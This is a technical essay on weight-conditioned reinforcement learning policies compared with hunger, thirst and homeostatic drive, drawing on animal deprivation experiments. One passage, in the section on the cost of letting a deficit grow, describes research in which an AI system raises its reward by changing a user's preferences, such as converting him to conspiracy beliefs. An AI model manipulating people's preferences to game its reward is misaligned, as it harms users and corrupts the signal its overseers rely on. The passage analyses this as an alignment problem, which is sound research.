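# Weight-conditioned policies compared with hunger, thirst and other need states

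## What a weight-conditioned policy is, and why it is compared with hunger and thirst

A weight-conditioned policy is a rule that chooses an artificial agent's actions based on its current situation and a list of weights, numbers that set how much each kind of reward currently counts. Once the rule is trained, a user can change the agent's behaviour by changing the weights, without retraining it. Hunger and thirst have a comparable effect on animals. If two rats know a cage equally well, but one has gone a day without water and the other a day without food, the first will head for the water and the second for the food. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have noticed the resemblance, and some have built models on it.

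### Reinforcement learning with a single reward

Weight-conditioned policies come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step the agent is in some state, which for a simple simulated forager might be its square on a grid. It takes an action, such as a step north, then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. A policy, usually written π, maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The agent's task is to find the policy that yields the most reward over the long run.

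Reward that comes soon usually counts for more than reward that comes late. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward by γᵏ if it is k steps further off. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.81 if it is two steps further off and 0.59 if five. The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards the agent goes on to collect. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. The value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with good estimates of Q needs only to pick the action with the highest estimate. Many algorithms alternate between estimating these values and adjusting the policy to exploit them.

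*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that in standard reinforcement learning theory, the designer of the model decides in advance what is rewarding and by how much. This is harmless for a program that plays a board game, because a win always has the same value. It fits animals badly, because a mouthful of water is worth a great deal to a very thirsty animal and almost nothing to one that has just drunk its fill.

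### Several rewards and a weight vector

Suppose the forager's grid holds a berry bush and a pond. A designer can keep the two kinds of reward separate by giving the agent a vector with one entry for food and one for water, so that a meal yields (1, 0) and a drink yields (0, 1). Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning. It suits problems in which the aims conflict. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that should stay in its lane and also keep its distance from an obstacle ahead.

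With a vector of rewards there is seldom one best policy. There is a set of defensible compromises, the Pareto frontier, which contains every policy that no other policy matches on all counts and beats on at least one. Picking from that set takes some statement of what matters. The usual statement is a weight vector w, with one entry per kind of reward, none of them negative, all of them adding up to 1. Linear scalarization then turns the reward vector into a single number by multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results:

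w·r = w_food × r_food + w_water × r_water

Suppose the bush is two steps beyond the next square, the pond is five steps beyond that square, and the episode ends with the first meal or drink. Going to the bush is worth 0.81 times the food weight, and going to the pond is worth 0.59 times the water weight. With equal weights, the agent should go to the bush. With weights of 0.2 for food and 0.8 for water, the bush is worth 0.16 and the pond 0.47, so the agent should go to the pond. The pond becomes the better choice when the food weight falls below about 0.42.

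A weighted sum can't represent every preference, though. Suppose an agent can choose among only three policies, with food and water returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The mixed policy scores 0.4 whatever the weights, while one of the other two always scores at least 0.5. No weight vector ever selects the mixed policy, even though it is on the frontier and would be a good choice for an animal that needs both food and water to survive. Weights also can't enforce a strict order of priority, such as water first no matter how much food is at stake. de las Heras Molins and colleagues acknowledge both limits but use linear weights, as most of the field does, because they are easy to implement and interpret.

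### Training one policy for every weight vector

The direct way to handle many weight vectors is to train many policies and pick the right one for each. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this multi-policy approach with the single-policy one, in which one network adapts its behaviour to the weights it receives. A single network can avoid duplicate learning, since two foragers that value water slightly differently still need to learn the same grid and the same way round the same wall.

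A weight-conditioned policy is a single policy that takes the reward weights as an input. Most papers call it preference-conditioned and write it as π(a|s,w), the probability of action a given state s and weight vector w. At the start of each training episode, which is one run from a starting position to an end point, the program draws a random weight vector, say 0.7 for food and 0.3 for water, and appends it to the agent's other inputs. The agent moves about the grid under its current policy while the program records the states, actions and reward vectors. The program then scores the record with w·r, so that a meal counts 0.7 and a drink 0.3 in this episode, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely in those states under those weights. The next episode uses a new draw, perhaps 0.1 and 0.9, and updates the same network. Over many thousands of episodes, the network is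 trained across the whole range of weights. It should then also work for weights that never came up exactly in training, since similar weights tend to call for similar behaviour.

Current systems differ from this sketch mainly in scale. The algorithm in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) draws its weights at the start of each episode and holds them fixed until the end. It also stores past steps with their unweighted reward vectors, so it can score an old step under newly drawn weights. A walk to the pond made when food mattered most can then be reused to train the policy for when water matters most. *PCHC* (2026) applies the method to a humanoid robot and feeds the weights in alongside the robot's sensor readings. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk under five weights, for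 energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness, while a separate reward with a fixed weight kept it on course. Each version of their training took 1.2 billion time steps.

Many of these systems have a second network, the critic, which estimates values. The training program uses these estimates to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In the version that de las Heras Molins and colleagues describe, the critic also receives the weight vector, but it outputs a separate value for each kind of reward. The program uses the weights to combine these values only when it updates the policy.

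After training, the user chooses the weights, which were previously drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a household robot that should prioritize speed in one setting, energy efficiency in another, and smooth, safe motion around people. The user can also change the weights during a task. In every case the weight is external, meaning that a user, a designer or a random number generator chooses it and nothing the agent does changes it. The forager's water weight, for example, stays at 0.8 however much it drinks.

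A network that receives weights as input may still learn to ignore them or respond to them in the wrong way. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use the word controllability for the degree to which changing the weights produces the intended change in behaviour. They argue that an agent with hardly any controllability can score well on the field's standard performance measures.

### Need states

An animal's body keeps certain regulated variables, such as its water, sodium and core temperature, within narrow bounds. A variable's set point is the level at which the animal doesn't need to act to correct it, and a deficit is how far the variable has fallen below that level. Drive combines all departures from set points into one number, which is zero when every variable is at its set point and grows as any of them moves away. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who used drive to explain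 how a bodily need leads to behaviour that meets it.

A deficit affects an animal's behaviour only if a signal of it reaches whatever controls that behaviour. This is the need signal. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which concerns simulated agents with internal states, uses the physiologists' term interoception for monitoring the body's internal condition, as distinct from perceiving the outside world. Hunger and thirst, in the sense used here, are the need signals for food and water.

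A living forager on the grid would go through a cycle. It loses water as it moves, so its deficit and thirst grow until the pond is worth the longer walk. Drinking reduces the deficit and the thirst, and the berries become attractive again.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds this circle into the reward by defining reward as a reduction in drive, so food has no fixed value. As Yoshida and colleagues explain, a given amount of a nutrient is rewarding to a hungry animal because it brings the body nearer to its set point, but punishing to an animal already at or past that point because it pushes the body away. With common choices of the drive function, the reward for a meal also rises with the food deficit and falls as an unrelated deficit, such as thirst, gets worse. Weight vectors produce a similar effect for a different reason. Their entries must add up to 1, so raising the weight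 on water means lowering at least one other weight.

### The resemblance

From the same square of the grid, the trained agent walks to the bush when its food weight is 0.8 and to the pond when the weight is 0.2. Similarly, at a fork in a familiar path, a hungry animal heads for food and a thirsty one for water. In both cases, the surroundings and what the agent or animal knows about them stay the same. The only change is in a signal that reflects how much food and water are worth at present, not the state of the outside world, and behaviour changes with it without any relearning.

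The time scales also match fairly well. *Neural Networks With Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2019) separates an animal's motivation from its state because the two change at different speeds. Each action changes the animal's state immediately, while its appetite barely changes during a single trial. A weight vector that is fixed for a whole episode is the extreme case of a slow variable.

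There is striking evidence that animals can manage without relearning. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, describe experiments in which rats learned to associate one lever with pleasant sugar juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. When the experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never been in before, they went for the salt lever straight away. A learner with one fixed reward signal would have kept avoiding that lever until it had tasted the salt again and found it good.

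Machine-learning researchers have used hunger and thirst to explain their mathematics. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote reward as a set of features of what happens multiplied by a weight vector w, and asked how an agent could adapt to a new w without learning from scratch. Their first example was that the appeal of water or food depends on whether an animal is thirsty or hungry. They suggested that w could represent the agent's taste at a given moment.

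Neuroscientists have made the comparison in the other direction, starting from need states. In *Neural Networks With Motivation* (2021, first posted as a preprint in 2019), Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues gave a value network two inputs: the agent's position and a motivation vector with entries for needs such as thirst and hunger. Millidge and colleagues describe their model of dopamine, a brain chemical, as "a simple multi-objective reinforcement learning model" that weights learned values for food and water by current need. The reward equation in all three multiplies some measure of each outcome by a number for how much it matters now, then adds the results.

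Fitting the same equation as thirst does not make a weight a need. Directly after the thirsty animal, Barreto and colleagues gave the example of a producer whose goods change in price, where each new price list is a new w. The mathematics fits this example equally well, but a price list is not a need. Shuvaev and colleagues noted that earlier work on multi-objective agents had introduced motivation for computational flexibility, without trying to model plausibly how animals decide. In their own simulation, the agent's visit to a resource resets its motivation for that resource to zero, which an external weight would not do.

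How close the resemblance is matters to the debate about consciousness in machines. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew up a widely used list of fourteen properties that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness, and *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) develops the method further. One property is agency, which means learning from feedback and choosing outputs in pursuit of goals. Reinforcement learning arguably suffices for that much, so what mainly separates one system from another is a further clause that gives extra credit for "flexible responsiveness to competing goals". The clause is based on the example of an animal that balances several homeostatic drives. If shifting a policy's weight from food to water counts as the same sort of thing, many robot controllers earn the extra credit, including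 one whose competing goals are arm swing and step width. Anyone who finds that absurd needs to explain what the animal has that the controller lacks.

The comparison raises three questions. Does the analogy hold when we compare in detail what deprivation does to animals with what weights do to trained agents? What changes when the weight comes from outside, instead of from a bodily variable that the agent's own eating and drinking push back towards a set point? And does a weight input make an agent flexible, or does it only give the agent a setting, like a washing machine dial that selects a programme regardless of the laundry?

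## Theory: weights set from outside and weights derived from a bodily deficit

Thirst and an external weight fit into the same equations, so we can work out where they behave alike and where they differ. The equations are those of homeostatic reinforcement learning, as given in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014). The paper's definitions yield a weight vector for any state of the body. This vector works like a user-supplied one for the next mouthful of food or water, but not over a whole meal or a day.

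### The drive function

Keramati and Gutkin treat the condition of the body as a point H in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as body water, glucose or temperature. The set points together form another point, H*. Drive measures the distance between the two:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i and h*ᵢ is its set point. An outcome K, such as a mouthful of water, moves the body from H to H + K. The reward for it is the resulting drop in drive:

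r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponent n and the root m determine how deficits turn into motivation. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. If water is the only need and its deficit is x, drive is x^(n/m). Because n exceeds m, this curve gets steeper as x grows, so a mouthful of water removes more drive from a very thirsty animal than from a nearly sated one. If n and m were equal, the curve would be a straight line and a mouthful would reduce drive by the same amount at every level of thirst. The requirement that m exceed 1 matters only when there are two or more needs, because it makes a deficit of one kind reduce the reward for relieving another.

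The steepening curve also makes the agent risk-averse. When n = 2 and m = 1, drive is the sum of the squared deficits. If the water deficit is 4, receiving two units of water for certain cuts drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12. A gamble with even odds of four units or nothing supplies the same amount on average, but its average reward is 8. An agent with a fixed weight on water would be indifferent between the two.

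Published versions of these formulas differ, sometimes enough to reverse their meaning. The 2014 article describes the case m = n = 1 as Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but the formula then gives the sum of the deviations. Euclidean distance requires m = n = 2, as Keramati and Gutkin wrote in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), the first version of the theory. But the 2011 paper also requires m to be greater than n, which would make water less rewarding as the animal became thirstier. The 2014 article also prints "greater than zero" in the inequality for competing needs. The sign should be "less than zero", because the article's text describes suppression. The review by Yoshida and colleagues gives the correct sign but uses m for the exponent. Here n is always the exponent and m the root.

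### A need as a weight vector

For a small outcome, the drop in drive is close to the slope of the drive function multiplied by the size of the outcome:

r ≈ w(H)·K, with wᵢ = −∂D/∂hᵢ

The weight on water is the rate at which drive falls as body water rises. If drive is the sum of squared deficits, this weight is twice the water deficit. A forager that is 4 units short of water and 2 short of food therefore has weights of 8 and 4. Dividing both by their total gives (2/3, 1/3), which a user could give to any weight-conditioned policy. For the next small intake of water or food, the forager and the policy with these weights rank their options in the same order.

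Keramati and Gutkin derived this approximation and noted that it recovers an older family of models, in which reward is the size of an outcome multiplied by a number that rises with deprivation. A related model, which *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) compares with its own, multiplies a learned value by a factor κ that represents the change in an animal's condition between training and testing. The factor is above 1 if the animal has become more deprived and below 1 if less deprived. It is never negative, so it can strengthen or weaken a learned value but can't turn a dislike into a liking.

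Making reward depend on need does not guarantee that an agent's behaviour will also depend on need. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, simulated an agent that stores one value for each action and updates it after every reward. When the agent's sodium rises past the set point, salt water becomes punishing, but the agent keeps choosing it until enough bad results have lowered the stored value. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that preferences switch slowly in their model, whereas animals can switch at once. Keramati and Gutkin (2011) address this by including the internal condition in the state that the agent responds to. Millidge and colleagues get immediate switching by weighting values by need, which amounts to using the linear approximation.

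Some robots fall between the two cases. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second network chooses the weights for a trained walking policy while the robot is moving. Its inputs are the robot's observations and the previous weights, and a softmax makes the new weights positive and sum to 1. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the weights, but it is weaker when the robot's posture or commands are changing fast. The weights are not strictly external, because the robot's own movements affect them, but they are not needs either, because no variable has a deficit that a particular action would correct.

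### Consumption lowers the weight

Drinking lowers a weight derived from a water deficit but does not change one set from outside. The table shows the forager starting with deficits of 4 for water and 2 for food. Each drink or bite reduces the matching deficit by one, and the forager has not yet eaten.

| Drinks so far | Reward for next drink | Reward for first bite | Next drink, fixed weights | First bite, fixed weights |
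|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first drink cuts the squared water deficit from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. The slope of 8 slightly overstates this reward because the deficit shrinks during the drink. After two drinks, another drink and a first bite are worth 3 each, so the forager is indifferent between them. With fixed weights, water would always be worth twice as much as food, and an agent with both within reach would never eat.

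The fifth drink takes the forager past its set point and earns −1. An external weight can't make a drink earn a negative reward, because the weight is never negative. Overshooting can also make a large drink worth less than a small one. With a water deficit of 1, one unit earns 1, two units earn 0 and three earn −3. A user could imitate all this by lowering the water weight after every drink, but the user would then be regulating the forager's water level.

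Multi-objective reinforcement learning can produce diminishing returns without a body if it doesn't use linear weights. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, consider an agent whose final score is a non-linear function of its total rewards. In their example, restated with food and water, the agent receives 4 units of one or the other by chance. It then chooses 4 units of either, and its score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that tracks what it has received picks whichever it lacks and always scores 4. An agent that sees only its present surroundings guesses wrong half the time and averages 2.

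The running total in this example plays the same role as body water or blood sugar. If the body loses nothing between meals and the agent doesn't discount, the agent's total drive reduction is a non-linear function of everything it has consumed. Homeostatic reward is then a special case of non-linear utility, and a need differs from a weight in that it makes the value of an outcome depend on earlier outcomes. The arithmetic is the same whether the formula is part of the agent or supplied by a designer.

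Because of this dependence, the agent must keep receiving reward information after training, even if it has stopped learning, as Vamplew and Foale observe. Otherwise it loses track of its totals. Estimates are not always good enough. For example, an agent that knew only the average of the first step, 2 units of each, would have to guess again. If it can't observe what it received, it does better to take a safe option worth 3 of each. A policy with linear weights doesn't need this information, because past rewards don't affect what it should do next.

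Digestion is slow, so animals also have to estimate what a mouthful will do for the body. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that they use taste to do this. The estimate determines the reward, while the actual nutrients determine what happens to the deficit. Saccharin therefore produces a reward but doesn't change the deficit or the weight that depends on it. Water delivered through a tube into the stomach reduces the deficit but produces no reward. In a weight-conditioned policy, rewards don't affect the weight, whether they are real or false.

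Keramati and Gutkin also model very palatable food by adding a constant T to the reward for each portion. With squared deficits, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, where K is the portion's nutritional content. A fixed bonus from outside therefore makes a homeostatic agent behave as if its body needed more food. For example, if T is 4 and a portion restores one unit, the agent eats two units more than it needs and then stops.

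### The cost of letting a deficit grow

Suppose a designer keeps the linear form but sets the water weight equal to the current deficit, so that reward is deficit times intake. This rewards the agent for making itself thirsty, even though it looks like a faithful model of thirst. If the deficit grows from 0 to 4 in four steps and the agent then drinks one unit per step until the deficit is back to 0, the agent earns 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. A second agent that loses and drinks the same four units over the same eight steps, but drinks after each loss, earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

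Drive-reduction reward removes the incentive to wait before drinking, because every increase in drive counts as a negative reward. With squared deficits, an agent that waits receives −1, −3, −5 and −7 as its deficit grows, then 7, 5, 3 and 1 as it drinks, for a total of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the earlier losses count for more than the later gains, and the total is −3.2, compared with −0.3 for an agent that drinks promptly. When reward is deficit times intake, waiting still earns more at this discount factor, 5.9 compared with 2.7.

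Keramati and Gutkin proved the general result. Write Dₜ for the drive at step t, and add up the discounted rewards γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁). Apart from the starting value D₀, every drive level appears twice in the sum: once with a minus sign, as the level at which a step ends, and once with a plus sign and one extra factor of γ, as the level at which the next step begins. Combining each pair gives

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

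The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so maximizing the left side minimizes the discounted sum of future drives. Collecting the most reward and staying closest to the set point are therefore the same objective. Keramati and Gutkin state the proof for paths that end at the set point, but the equation also holds for a body that never stops losing water, as long as its drive stays within some limit.

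If γ is exactly 1, the last term disappears. Total reward then depends only on where the body starts and finishes, so an agent could nearly die of thirst on the way without lowering its total. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future, but the argument depends on their definition of reward. An agent whose reward at each step was minus its current drive would have a reason to stay near the set point without any discounting.

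The equation also connects the theory to reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it is the difference in some potential, a number attached to each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes this extra reward as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential, and notes that an agent can't gain from it by going round in a circle. Drive-reduction reward contains a term of exactly this kind, with minus the drive as the potential:

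Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

The first bracket is the shaping term, which gives the agent immediate feedback on its progress but does not affect which policy is best. The small penalty at the end for being away from the set point does affect which policy is best. This may be why Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, found that the difference in drive worked best among the homeostatic rewards they compared in simulation. Deficit times intake is not the difference in any potential, so an agent can gain net reward by going through a series of states and returning to where it started.

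The profitable circle is one case of a wider problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can alter the preferences of the people they serve. If each step is scored by the person's preferences at that moment, a system can raise its score by changing those preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a user who dislikes conspiracy theories rates the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. A policy that lets a forager become dehydrated so that water will be worth more has the same structure.

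Carroll and colleagues also examine scoring every step by the preferences the person had at the start. A weight-conditioned policy learns under this rule, since its weights stay fixed during each training episode. It has no incentive to deprive itself, but also none to prevent later thirst. Connecting a thirst gauge to its weight input after training would not give it an incentive to dehydrate itself, because it never learned that its actions could change the weight. Training it with the gauge already connected, and with reward equal to weight times intake, would create that incentive.

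### Competition between needs, and the strength of a need

With squared deficits, thirst has no effect on the reward for food, but it does when m is greater than 1. For example, with n = 4, m = 3 and a food deficit of 2, the weight on food is about 1.68 if the forager has no water deficit and about 0.25 if its water deficit is 4. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with the observation that a very thirsty animal works less for food.

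The formula for the weights shows what this suppression can affect:

wᵢ = (n/m) × xᵢⁿ⁻¹ × S^(1/m − 1)

where xᵢ is the deficit in variable i and S is the sum of all the deficits, each raised to the power n. The last factor is the same for every need. It lowers the weight on food, but it scales the weight on water equally, so it cancels out of any comparison between the two. In the example, the water weight is eight times the food weight because the water deficit is twice as large and n − 1 is 3. The value of m has no bearing on that ratio. Suppression of this kind can make a thirsty forager less willing to climb a hill for berries, but it can't tip a choice between a sip and a bite.

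Weights that must add up to 1 have the opposite limitation, because they preserve the ratio but lose the overall level. Under the squared-deficit rule, a forager with deficits of 4 and 2 has weights of 8 and 4, and one with deficits of 1 and 0.5 has weights of 2 and 1. Both pairs of weights become (2/3, 1/3) when scaled to add up to 1, so a weight-conditioned policy can't distinguish a forager with large deficits from one with small ones.

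If only food and water are at stake, rescaling the weights loses nothing, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The level of need matters when something else has a fixed value. Suppose walking to the pond takes 3 units of effort. The first drink gives the forager in trouble a reward of 7, so the walk is worthwhile, but it gives the other only 1, so staying put is better. A designer can preserve this difference by giving effort its own entry in the weight vector. If effort has a weight of 1 before rescaling, the two foragers' weights for water, food and effort become (0.62, 0.31, 0.08) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), which lead to the right choice in each case. The constraint therefore hides the strength of a need only if the vector leaves out everything that competes with needs.

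Level also matters when an agent chooses with some randomness. Uchida and colleagues use the common rule in which the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference between their values. At a standard setting of that rule, a forager with values of 2 and 1 chooses the better action 73% of the time, and a forager with values of 8 and 4 does so 98% of the time. After rescaling, both foragers choose it 58% of the time.

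Keramati and Gutkin (2011) propose something similar for habits. They assume that a habit stores the value of an action without any record of what the action yields, so when an animal's needs change, it can't adjust only the habits that now matter. The best it can do is multiply all the stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old. A hungrier animal would then perform all its habits more vigorously, including those that lead to water. The adjustment is crude even when all deficits grow in proportion. Raising two deficits from 1 and 0.5 to 4 and 2 multiplies the squared-deficit drive by sixteen but the weights only by four.

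### Preparing for a need that has not arisen

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives a value function for a weight-conditioned policy in which a single weight vector multiplies the entire future return. The function estimates how much reward is to come if the current weights last. The policy can respond to a change of weights mid-episode, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues note, but only after the change occurs.

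Suppose the forager is at the pond with no water deficit and is about to cross four steps of dry ground, losing one unit of water at each. If it sets off at once, its squared deficits are 1, 4, 9 and 16, a total of 30. If it first drinks two units more than it needs, it starts with a surplus of 2 and ends with a deficit of 2, so the squared deviations are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, a total of 10. A homeostatic agent that knows the route and doesn't discount too steeply will therefore drink before it is thirsty. Drinking has no value under a policy with a water weight of zero, or for an agent whose reward is deficit times intake, since that agent's deficit at the pond is zero.

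Keramati and Gutkin worked out a similar case in 2011, in which a signal tells an animal that it is about to get cold. By shivering in advance it can raise its temperature by k degrees before a drop of l degrees. Its discounted reward is

−(1 − γ) × [d(k) + γd(l − k)]

where d(k) is the drive from being k degrees away from the set point. If γ is close to 1, the best k is about half of l, so the animal should be somewhat too warm first and somewhat too cold afterwards. If γ is exactly 1, every k earns zero and there is nothing to gain from preparing. The shape of the drive function matters too. If drive rises in a straight line with deviation, the best k is zero for any γ below 1, because an extra degree of warmth now costs more than the degree of cold it later prevents.

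The 2014 article applies the theory to an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, which shows that the cue had come to trigger a warming response. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could respond to the cue either by warming up or by doing nothing, with ethanol following an hour later in both cases. The reward for each choice was the discounted drop in drive over the next 24 hours. The agents learned to warm up, and their temperature overshot the set point when no ethanol followed.

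Keramati and Gutkin argue against the incentive salience account because it multiplies a learned value by present need. The animal's temperature is normal at the time of the cue, so such a model gives it no reason to warm up. The same objection applies to a weight-conditioned policy whose weights follow the body's current deficits. Yoshida and colleagues add that a homeostatic agent may also move away from a set point on purpose if its variables affect one another. They give the example of infection, where a period of raised temperature helps the immune system return to normal.

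To plan this way, an agent needs the right reward and must also learn how its needs will change, which it can do only if they change during training. The multi-objective literature mostly treats a change of weights as an event outside the problem. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) compares it to a change of government that alters priorities for military spending, and recommends preparing a set of policies so that one can be chosen to fit the new priorities. This is sensible when nobody can forecast those priorities and the agent's actions won't affect them. Thirst, however, is predictable, and drinking affects it. A designer could create what is in effect a homeostatic agent by training a policy on weights that rise with time and fall with consumption, and penalizing the rise as well as rewarding the fall.

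### What the equations leave open

The equivalence between collecting reward and staying near the set point is a theorem about the best possible behaviour under one definition of reward. It doesn't show that an animal or a trained network behaves that way, or that a brain computes drive. The exponents are also uncertain. Uchida and colleagues took theirs from the 2014 article and say they did not fully investigate them, although how one need suppresses another depends on those values. Keramati and Gutkin limit the theory to rewards that correspond to a regulated variable, and leave open how to extend it to rewards such as company or novelty. They also hold the set point fixed, and suggest that a set point that shifts with experience might help explain addiction and obesity.

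Experiments can test whether an animal's reward follows the whole drive function or only its slope. Keramati and Gutkin propose giving a slightly deprived animal outcomes of increasing size. If reward is need times amount, it should keep rising. If it is drive reduction, it should rise, level off and then fall once the outcome overshoots the set point. In a second test, the animal chooses the order of an equal gain and loss. With a water deficit of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, gaining two units and then losing them is worth 0.4, while losing two and then regaining them is worth −1.2. An animal that regulates its water should therefore choose to drink first.

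## Behavioural experiments: how deprivation changes what animals choose

An animal that kept separate values for food, water and salt, and weighted them by its current needs, would change its choices as soon as its needs changed. Rats sometimes do this, even when they have never had the need before. But in other experiments, rats keep working for food after eating their fill, and fish prefer a feeding place because they were hungry when they learned about it.

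Most of these experiments end with an extinction test, in which the animal can see the cue or press the lever but gets no food or drink. The animal can't learn during the test what the food or drink is now worth, so any change in its behaviour must come from what it had already learned and its current state.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with levers that came out of the cage wall. One lever, together with a sound, signalled that salt water three times as salty as seawater was about to enter the rat's mouth through a tube. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. Pressing a lever had no effect on what the rat received. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever,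 and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

The experimenters then injected two drugs that mimic the hormonal signals of sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and began sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Later that day salt water followed the lever again, but this did not make the lever more attractive.

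After several days with free access to salt, the rats' sodium levels recovered and they lost most of their interest in the lever. This reversal is weaker evidence than the original switch because the rats had been drinking a milder salt solution while their need subsided, so they had a chance to learn that salt was losing its value. Older work supports the original switch. For example, rats short of sodium drink more of an almond or banana solution if that flavour once came with salt.

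Whether a weight-conditioned policy could pass this test depends on its reward vector. If salt water counts as −1, no weight will make the policy approach the lever, because weights are never negative. If the vector instead has one entry for sodium and one for taste, a squirt of salt water could yield (1, −1). The squirt is then worth −1 with weights of 0 and 1, and 0.6 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A policy trained with both sets of weights would switch as the rats did.

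But the rats had trained with only one weight. A network that had only ever received a sodium weight of zero would never have been rewarded for approaching salt, so nothing in its training would lead it to start when the weight rose. An agent with a separate value for each kind of reward can learn how much sodium to expect from each cue even while sodium is worth nothing to it. The dopamine model of Millidge and colleagues reproduces the salt result this way. The experiment therefore favours separate values over a policy that has learned its response to each weight by practice.

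### A state factor that multiplies or adds

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such switches. Incentive salience is the power of a cue to attract an animal and make it want what the cue signals. Zhang and colleagues separate it from the pleasure of the reward and from the value the animal has learned. The learned value stays in memory unchanged, and a state factor κ modifies it each time the animal meets the cue. The model has two versions:

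pull = κr + γV

pull = (r + log κ) + γV

Here r is the learned value of the reward that the cue directly signals, V is the learned value of what comes after, and γ is the discount factor. When κ is 1, the animal's state is the same as during training and both formulas return the learned value. Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of sodium makes salt cues more attractive without affecting sugar cues.

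The multiplying version never changes the sign of a learned value, so it can't explain the salt lever, but the adding version can. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the learned value of the salt cue approaches −1.3. A κ of 2 raises this to about −0.6, and a κ of 5 raises it to about 0.3.

A negative κ would also turn dislike into liking, but it would reverse the animal's ranking. If three salt solutions have values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the most disliked solution the best. Adding 4 makes all three attractive and keeps the mildest one the best, which Zhang and colleagues consider closer to what animals do. A weight vector can reproduce this only if the designer adds an entry that is 1 for anything salty, however strong.

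The model's weakness is that it has no independent way to determine how large κ should be for a given loss of sodium, so it can describe the switch but could not have predicted its strength. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also objects that the model needs two mechanisms for different situations. The paper's alternative multiplies the size of an outcome by the current deficit, which becomes negative when the animal has too much, so one formula covers both attraction and aversion.

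### Working for food that the animal no longer needs

In 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine reported a result that looks like the opposite of the salt experiment's. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes the design. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had eaten the same pellets earlier, when they were not hungry. After training, some rats got unlimited food while the others stayed on their restricted diet, and all then took an extinction test. Among the well-fed rats, those that had previously eaten the pellets while well fed pressed less than the hungry rats, while the rest pressed as much as the hungry rats.

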